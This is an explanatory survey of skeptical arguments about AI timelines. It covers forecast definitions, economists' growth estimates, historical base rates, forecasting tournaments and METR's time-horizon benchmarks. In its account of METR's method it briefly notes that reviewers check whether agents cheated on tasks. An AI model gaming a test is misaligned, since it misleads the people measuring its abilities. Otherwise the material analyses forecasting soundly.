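# Skeptical Views on AI Timelines and How to Weigh Them in a Forecast

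## What AI timelines are and who doubts the fast ones

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the economy. Researchers, economists, AI companies and amateur forecasters publish them, and their dates differ by decades. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027. A month earlier Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, still stood by a forecast that AI would replace about 5% of human work over ten years.

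In this debate, a skeptic expects a milestone to arrive later, or an effect to be smaller, than in the fast forecasts. An optimist expects the milestone to arrive soon, but may well dread it. Mother Jones, for example, quotes Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry" about his own forecast.

### The parts of a forecast

A forecast of AI timelines needs a defined event and a probability that it will have happened by each date, so "AGI by 2030" is incomplete. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ enough that two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has arrived. A forecaster therefore has to say what would count as the event having happened. The probabilities for each date form a distribution. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely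 as not to have happened, and an 80% interval runs from the date by which it has a 10% chance of having happened to the date by which it has a 90% chance.

The choice of event can move a forecaster's median by decades, even if their beliefs stay the same. The invented numbers below show one forecaster's probability that each event will have happened by the end of a given year.

| Event | 2028 | 2032 | 2040 | 2050 | Median |
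|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates most coding | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 2028 |
| AI outperforms professionals in every desk job | 10% | 35% | 60% | 75% | about 2037 |
| The world economy grows 15% in a year | 1% | 5% | 20% | 35% | after 2050, if ever |

The second event comes later than the first largely because of the word "every", which makes the date depend on the job that is hardest to automate. Its 80% interval runs from 2028 to past 2050, so giving only "2037" would hide how uncertain the forecast is. The third event requires firms to reorganize around AI, and probably requires factories and power stations too. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, and "explosive growth" usually means roughly ten times that rate. In many public arguments about timelines, one person is giving a date for coding and the other a date for growth, so they may not disagree at all.

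The conditions attached to a forecast matter as much as its definitions. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Quoting her calculation without the "if" would misrepresent it as a prediction.

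Medians also change with the news, so each one needs the date when it was recorded. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into one by a fixed rule. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the site's date for a strong form of AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. By late July 2026, it had moved back to October 2032.

The same source illustrates why the shape of a distribution matters, not just its median. AI companies have grown quickly by drawing chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses. Wiblin points out that if that growth continues, AI will absorb a huge fraction of all three by 2032, leaving little slack. Someone who believes this should put a lot of probability on 2028 to 2032 and a thinner, longer tail after that.

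### The chain from chips to growth

Most fast forecasts rely on the same chain of causes. Companies spend money on compute, the processing power they use to train, test and run AI systems. Compute, together with data and better methods, makes models more capable. More capable models succeed at real work, including AI research, and so speed that research up. Firms and workers adopt the models, and economic output rises. The chain has two feedback loops. In one, called recursive self-improvement, faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. In the other, revenue from adoption pays for more compute.

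Automating most coding requires only the first three links in the chain, while 15% growth requires nearly all of them. Small doubts compound, so a forecaster who gives each of six links an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, is left with about a 26% chance that all six hold. Most skeptics, though, accept several links and dispute one or two rather than doubting all of them equally.

The best-known doubter at the first link, compute and money, is the philosopher Toby Ord. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, improved greatly in 2024 and 2025. Ord argues, in Wiblin's summary, that much of that gain came from letting models think for longer. Increasing thinking time from nothing to a minute was feasible, but increasing it to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary use would take more chips than exist. Wiblin is not sure the argument holds, because AI companies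 have so far found something new to scale each time the old method ran into diminishing returns.

Benchmarks are meant to measure model ability, the second link. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, so researchers can draw one trend line across years even though the individual tests kept changing.

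Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT, cannot produce human-level AI alone. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports the latest version of his argument, from an interview that appeared on November 7. He says companies have quietly wrapped their models in conventional software since late 2023, and he takes this as support for the hybrid systems he had long recommended. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argued in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, that scaling up language models would not be enough, and that machines need a learned internal model of how the world works in order to plan. Ege Erdil mostly doubts that AGI is close. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled his 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu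 "AGI is still 30 years away".

METR's time horizon is meant to connect test scores to real work by expressing a model's ability in terms of human working time. METR records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in the stricter version. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Skeptics dispute, in large part, how far these results carry over to messier jobs.

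Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that handing tasks to AI translates directly into faster progress. Replying to a chart on AI-led research that Anthropic published in September 2026, he wrote that handing AI a task, automating that task, automating the whole process, and speeding up progress are four different things. He cites software as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write almost all of their code but ship only moderately faster and still need engineers. He attributes this to the work between tasks, which people still do and which is essential and hard to write down as an instruction.

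In late 2026, the most heated argument was over how much capable models would speed up AI research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that this feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Using the best data he could find, he estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. His main reason is diminishing returns, since each further advance in AI takes more research effort than the last.

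Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology through firms and institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) separate the invention of AI methods, the building of applications and their adoption, and argue that each proceeds at its own pace. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, disputes both that diffusion will be slow and that AI progress has strict speed limits in *ai as profoundly abnormal technology*.

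Acemoglu estimates the last link, economic output. According to Inc. Russia's summary of his July 2026 essay, he thinks that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of the work in the US economy. Judging by how electricity and computers spread, he expects firms to automate only a quarter of that within ten years, or 5% of all work. The corresponding effect on GDP is about 1.5% over the whole decade. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* quotes him calling the 5% "no more than a guesstimate", and the result does depend almost entirely on the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* page shows that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got a very different answer by putting different assumptions into the same formula for total factor productivity (output per combined unit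 of labor and capital).

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, wrote the 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Aghion and Benjamin Jones. The paper shows how the tasks that remain hard to improve can hold back an economy that has automated nearly everything else. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output.

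There is already some evidence that AI adoption can grow quickly while its effect on productivity lags. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly finished in June, finds that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and the effect on national productivity looks small so far. These findings are consistent with both camps' views, because optimists will see the small effect as a delay and skeptics will see it as normal for a new technology.

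### Who stands where

| Person | Link in dispute | Position | Latest statement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Compute and money | Longer thinking time was mostly a one-off gain | January 2026, through Wiblin |
| Gary Marcus | Model ability | Neural networks need conventional software around them | November 7, 2026, through Infobae |
| Yann LeCun | Model ability | Language models lack a model of the world | 2022 |
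| Ege Erdil | Model ability | AGI is about 30 years off | 2025 |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Real work, adoption | Effects arrive over decades | April 2025 (both); September 2026 or later (Narayanan) |
| Ramez Naam | Faster AI research | The loop is 5 to 10 times too weak | September 2026 |
| Daron Acemoglu | Adoption, output | 5% of work and 1.5% of GDP in ten years | October 2026 |
| Charles Jones | Output | Tasks that are hard to improve limit growth | 2017 |
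| *For contrast:* Daniel Kokotajlo | Faster AI research | Intelligence explosion in 2027 | November 2026 |
| *For contrast:* Ajeya Cotra | Faster AI research | Superintelligence possible within a year if acceleration compounds | November 6, 2026 |
| *For contrast:* Dwarkesh Patel | Faster AI research | AI research will yield to AI much as mathematics did | November 2026 |

The entries for LeCun, Erdil and Jones are old for this field, and any of the three may have changed their views since. Patel has changed his emphasis. He once wrote an essay on why he did not think AGI was right around the corner. One reason was that models do not keep learning on the job as a new employee does. By November 2026, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he was arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI had just become superhuman.

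The optimists' statements came in response to a report METR published on November 5, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. In the following weeks, several people who follow the field shortened their timelines or became more outspoken. Others did not. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the doubters.

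### What makes a skeptic credible

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives the most useful account of the skeptical position as it stood that November. He criticizes what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which combines three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. He calls his own attitude "responsible AI scepticism", which requires acknowledging how fast AI has improved. In his view, a responsible skeptic does not deny what AI systems can demonstrably do, confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall, or assume that human abilities rest on something no machine could copy.

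Williams's test rules out much popular commentary. Wiblin describes a story, common among journalists and academics, in which progress has more or less stopped and AI is basically useless. Nobody who believes that can pass the test. Marcus is harder to classify. The phrase about hitting a wall comes from his 2022 essay, which Williams links to as an example of what to avoid, but the essay also recommended combining neural networks with symbolic software.

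Besides checking that a skeptic accepts the measurements, a forecaster deciding how much weight to give the view should look for a cause that would slow a particular link and a claim that could turn out false. "Hype always disappoints" has neither. Acemoglu's forecast has both, and he concedes that models have improved faster than he expected. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to put probabilities on their thesis, which makes it harder to score, but they did try to make predictions whose failure would count against it.

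Naam does well here because he made a claim that evidence could test, though being specific also made it easier to show him wrong. In September he argued, among other things, that there was no sign yet of AI progress speeding up. Less than six weeks later, METR's report gave some evidence of a speedup. It doesn't settle the matter, because METR relied on Anthropic's internal capability index and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Later that month, OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress. Naam had also warned readers that he might be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

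Williams also stresses the limits of the skeptical case. One general reason for doubt is the base rate, or how often events of a given kind have happened before. By that measure, the largest and fastest transformation in history is unlikely before anyone looks at the details. But he knows of no knockdown skeptical argument, so a responsible skeptic has to allow that the fast forecasts might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. The arguments also show less than people tend to assume: at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and change more gradual. In his view, the strongest of them give reason to doubt the speed and scale of the change but not its direction. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, a conversation with Mounk, he expects a change at least as large as the Industrial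 Revolution, in much less time.

That fits Naam and Ord well, but it fits Acemoglu badly. In the posts collected in Joshua Gans's *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Acemoglu grants that current models have impressive capabilities but suggests that the labs may be building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". He wants developers to build tools that make workers better at their jobs, and he thinks they are focusing on replacing workers instead. His 5% is a claim about speed and scale, but this complaint is about the technology's direction, so faster progress would not resolve it.

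## The argument from history: past technologies and past predictions

The argument from base rates, which Williams sums up as "Crazy things rarely happen", requires no knowledge of how AI works. Its best numbers come from economic growth. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. At that rate it doubles every 35 years. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists what people close to the AI industry expect instead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% or more. At 30%, the economy would double in less than three years. The American record contains nothing like that, so a skeptic gives such growth a low probability and wants strong evidence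 before raising it.

But electricity and computers may have made a large difference by keeping growth steady at 2%. If new ideas get harder to find, growth might have slowed without them.

### Predictions that missed their dates

Skeptics also point to failed predictions of automation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later radiologists were still reading scans, and by 2025 the profession had gained jobs. Hinton had based his conclusion about the occupation on only one of its tasks.

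Forecasters have been getting driverless cars wrong for much longer, according to a history by the Israeli motoring site iCar (2026). At the 1939 New York World's Fair, the designer Norman Bel Geddes presented a city whose roads would steer its cars by electromagnetic fields, and he expected it to exist by 1960. General Motors, RCA, Ford and others later developed roads with cables under the asphalt, and some of the trials worked. The companies expected to sell these systems by 1975, but the trials had covered only hundreds of meters, and the cost of wiring highways across the country ended the projects. By September 2026 driverless cars, now guided by their own sensors and computers, were covering millions of kilometers a day, mainly in big American and Chinese cities. That was still a tiny fraction of one percent of all driving, or not much more. Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's self-driving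 work, gave part of the explanation in a 2025 interview when he said that the cars did not yet pay for themselves and that people in remote control centers still helped to run them.

A bet is better evidence than a list of remembered failures, because both sides choose the test in advance. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports winning a bet about the future of autonomous vehicles, made with his friend Ryan Avent in 2010 and due in March 2026. He announces the result without restating the terms. Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers by then, so the winner would depend on whether the bet was that they would exist or that they would be common.

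The same problem affects the whole list, since a missed date is weak evidence that the predicted thing will never happen. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was wrong, but about a year after the September deadline, even Narayanan was describing many software teams as having AI write almost all of their code. Adding a year or two to Amodei's date would have been a better response to the miss than dismissing the prediction entirely.

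The famous failures are also a selective sample. A fair base rate would require a sample of predictions chosen without knowing their outcomes, and it would have to include forecasts that were too slow. For example, in 2022 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The famous failures justify wider intervals and later dates for anything that requires changing a whole occupation or road system, but they don't show how much later those dates should be.

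### What to count

A base rate also depends on which events the forecaster counts, and this choice can change the estimate by a factor of more than twenty. If the event is a lasting acceleration of growth on the scale of the farming revolution or the Industrial Revolution, it has happened twice in about 12,000 years, which implies a chance of slightly more than 1% in any given 75-year period.

Counting doublings of world output instead of years gives a higher chance of another acceleration in the next 75 years, about 27%. On rough estimates, output took about a thousand years to double under farming, so about ten doublings separated the agricultural and industrial revolutions. At today's growth rate, the next 75 years would contain roughly three more. Neither this estimate nor the one based on years deserves much trust, because both rest on the same two events. But counting doublings makes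 sense if a bigger economy supports more people who can invent things, because the size of the economy should then matter more than the number of years that have passed.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) uses a statistical model to forecast economic growth from its long-run history. Psychologists call a forecast from the details of a case an inside view, and a forecast from base rates an outside view. Skeptics usually claim the outside view, but in Roodman's account the reasonable inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will have less catching up to do. To test this, he estimates how the growth rate has changed with the size of the world economy since at least 10,000 BCE, allowing for random shocks. The fitted model implies that an explosion of output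 is almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047.

The 2047 date deserves less weight than a forecast that accounts for present conditions. Figures for ancient output are partly guesswork, and world growth has been slower since about 1970 than in the decades just before. The model also has output eventually becoming infinite, which is impossible. Roodman concludes only that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Even that weakens the claim that history simply supports the skeptics.

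The choice of history also affects real forecasts. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, predicted that the US economy would grow by 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, with an 80% interval from 11% to 85%. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of the past as a series of growth eras, each much faster than the last. Superforecasters and economists, as groups, gave a median of 2.5%.

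### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

Suppose one person starts with a 1% probability that explosive growth will happen this century, and another starts with 25%. Both then see the same new evidence and agree on how strong it is. To update correctly under Bayes' rule, each person converts their probability into odds and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if explosive growth were coming than if it were not.

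With a likelihood ratio of 3, the first person's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. The second person's odds go from 1:3 to 3:3, or 50%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 24 percentage points to 47. The table continues the example with further evidence of the same strength.

| Pieces of evidence | Starting from 1% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
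| 0 | 1% | 25% |
| 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 75% |
| 4 | 45% | 96% |
| 6 | 88% | 99.6% |

So the two do converge, but only with a good deal of independent evidence. Six benchmarks that all rise because of the same new model count as little more than one piece of evidence.

### The attempts at persuasion

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament that tested this on real disagreements. Participants forecast dozens of long-run questions, explained their reasoning and read one another's arguments. They could earn rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand the other side. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster began at 5% and ended at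 2.5%, while the median AI expert began and ended at 25%, so the experts' median went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

Some of Asterisk's figures need correcting against the institute's own. Asterisk counts 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote jointly with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and the experts came from several fields. More importantly, few of them answered the growth question. In the institute's breakdown, the final superforecaster median of 2.75% comes from 34 people, and the AI experts' 25% comes from just five. When the institute surveyed participants again after the tournament, the median was 3% among 78 superforecasters, 5% among 23 AI experts, and 10% among experts of all kinds. The experts' number was still higher, but the tenfold gap that Asterisk tries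 to explain may be due in large part to who happened to answer.

There is better evidence of lasting disagreement on the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed paper on the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that the groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened. One would expect this if the disagreement came mostly from their starting assumptions.

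The Forecasting Research Institute followed up in April and May 2023 with a smaller and more intensive project, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Asterisk reports that each person did 20 to 80 hours of work, while the institute gives a range of 25 to 100 hours, with a median of 80 for the skeptics and 31 for the concerned group. The forecasts were about human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, so the result applies to growth only by analogy.

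Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion explains little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

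The two groups also largely agreed on how capable AI would be by 2100, which is often treated as the main dispute. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by then, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. The groups relied on different parts of history. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

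### Whether the arguments are weak

Asterisk's article, written by a skeptic of explosive growth, says the arguments in this debate are too weak to justify a large change in people's starting beliefs. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it about AI. The article's example is a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which the growth rate passes 20% and keeps climbing under some assumptions, while growth continues as usual under others. A reader who didn't already know which assumptions to believe would learn little from the model about which future to expect.

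The article concedes that this explanation is nearly a tautology if a weak argument just means one that fails to persuade. It still seems to be a large part of the truth. It explains why well-informed people who understood each other barely changed their minds, without assuming that either side was foolish.

But it can't be the whole explanation, because the two sides also disagree about how strong the arguments are. When the superforecasters went from 5% to 2.5% on growth, they roughly halved their odds. If the AI experts had given the same arguments the same weight, they would have dropped from 25% to about 14%, but they didn't move. With five experts, this may be noise, but the adversarial collaboration points the same way. The concerned group was more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. This is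 a disagreement about likelihood ratios, which the example assumed the two Bayesians shared.

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence confirming what they already think, especially when the answer won't come soon enough to prove them wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how much risk other people saw. The overestimate is harder to explain without bias, but the forecasts are weak evidence of it, because anyone who sincerely expects a slow start and then an explosion would make similar ones.

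Some economists think the disagreement is more specific than a clash of worldviews, which would make it easier to resolve. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces it largely to economists' belief in production bottlenecks, or "weak links". *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) traces it to three assumptions, each with predictions that people can already test. Both accounts identify things a forecaster can measure, which is an advantage over Asterisk's account. They are still compatible with Asterisk's, because a belief in bottlenecks may come from watching earlier technologies.

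Evidence of that kind may persuade skeptics when arguments have not. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Impressive results alone may not be enough, however, since these skeptics already expected very capable AI this century. They doubted that it would transform the world quickly, and even people who assume human-level AI will arrive are split on that question. By October 2025, the 174 forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after it arrived.

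## Whether test scores show what AI can do in real work

METR's chart of time horizons is probably the most widely shared evidence for fast AI timelines. The AI Futures Project has called the test behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Nathan Witkin quotes and disputes that claim in *Against the METR graph*. He thinks people can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

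Until recently, outsiders had little to compare the chart with. In September 2026 OpenAI published how often AI agents (models that use software tools and take many steps on their own) had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. Google later released a similar chart, and OpenAI updated its figures in November. Agents do far worse in these records than METR's tests would suggest, but at OpenAI they are improving quickly. Forecasters can allow for a gap between tests and work if its size stays the same, but a growing gap would delay their dates much more than a constant one.

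### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by rewriting part of it. METR calculates a time horizon from tasks like these in four steps.

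1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people look for any in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from two hours to four.
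4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizon on METR's original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, then a record, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The odds of success therefore fall from 4 to 1 on 27-minute tasks to 1 to 1 on 289-minute tasks, which means they vary with task length raised to the power of about −0.58. If the same curve held as far as 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, Opus 4.5 would reach that rate only on tasks that take a person about 7 seconds.

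The 7-second figure comes from the formula, and METR has not measured it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result.

A different curve would give a very different result. Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. The chance of success, p, then halves every time the task length, t, increases by H, so p = 0.5^(t/H). The table applies both curves to Opus 4.5.

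| Chance of success | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate, which implies that an AI model's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For the earlier AI models that Kwa and colleagues tested, it was about a fifth as long. Opus 4.5 fit Ord's model less well, failing at short tasks much more often than predicted.

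METR's results for GPT-5 suggest one reason for the mismatch. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded at about a third in all six attempts, failed at another third in all six, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had run a constant risk of failure, fewer than one task in ten would have had the same result all six times. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. An employer who learned which kinds of task an agent can do could rely on it more than the horizon implies, but would otherwise have to check all its work.

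The horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone, but when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

### Clean tests and messy jobs

Witkin mainly objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and he takes much of his evidence from METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Because a program has to score the answers, the tasks leave little room for value judgments. The agent never has to deal with other agents, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

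These are good reasons to distrust the absolute numbers, but weaker reasons to distrust the trend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at similar rates on both. If real work followed the same pattern, METR's chart would overstate what AI can do today but show roughly the right rate of progress. However, a program can score even METR's messiest tasks, and Kwa and colleagues did not rule out a much slower trend in software engineers' actual work.

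The way METR measures task length is another reason to expect a gap between test scores and real work. When METR compared people fixing problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Likewise, an eight-hour horizon does not mean a day of an experienced employee's work.

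Another feature of the timing probably makes the horizons too short. In the largest group of tasks, only 286 of 558 timed attempts by people succeeded. METR averages the times of only the successful attempts, so a task that half the people failed can look shorter than it is.

Passing a test is also easier than producing work that someone will accept. METR reported in March 2026 that the people in charge of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real programming problems. If the same were true of METR's tasks, an agent that passed 80% of the time would satisfy a reviewer only about 40% of the time. The agent's 80% horizon would be much shorter, or disappear, even though the agent was the same.

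### Whether AI makes people faster

METR's 2025 randomized controlled trial is the best-known case of AI scoring well on tests without speeding up real work. Experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. The best models of that time already had 50% horizons of around 50 minutes, so AI with scores like those could still slow down people who knew their code well.

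The 19% figure is too old to use as evidence about the tools of late 2026. In a February 2026 follow-up, quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but had "only very weak evidence" of how much. The spread of AI had distorted the new experiment, which needed developers to do some of their work without AI. If those who gain most from AI refuse to take part, or withhold the tasks where it helps most, the trial will understate the benefit.

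Surveys avoid that problem but have others. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from a 1.4-fold to a 2-fold increase. It warned that there were reasons to doubt numbers that large. AI also changes which tasks people take on. A developer can now build a minor tool in an hour instead of a week, but the tool may add little to the value of the developer's work.

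On November 30, METR described a pilot study with a different design. It gave all participants the same task, speeding up a model-training script, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had to work without AI, but a study like this can only measure how much more one model helps than another.

### Judgment and slow feedback

METR has also tried to make its tests less tidy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, an update published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

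The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgment, and models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

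Skeptics have a plausible explanation for this pattern. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for success. This works best when a program can check the answer immediately. A researcher who chooses a new direction may not know for months whether the choice was good, and even then colleagues may disagree. If AI learns mainly where feedback is fast, the horizon could keep doubling every few months while its ability to choose worthwhile research improves slowly. The same doubt applies to the speedup that METR found at Anthropic, because that estimate also concerns well-specified tasks.

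Optimists can answer that AI's judgment may be improving at a similar rate to its other skills, but from a lower level. In July 2025, METR looked at nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The time horizons differed in length, but most grew at rates similar to the one for software. This is limited evidence about judgment, because benchmarks in all those fields need some way of scoring the answers. The new judgment tasks can't settle the question yet either, because there are no earlier results to compare them with, and a score of zero useful designs doesn't show whether the models were close.

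Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the weak results, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

When work is well specified, agents can complete very long tasks despite weak judgment. In early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR described in April 2026, agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. An agent copying an existing program can check each part of its work against the original. So how soon an agent can discover its mistakes may be a better guide to a task's difficulty than the task's length.

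### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. An average across these categories depends heavily on which tasks researchers delegate.

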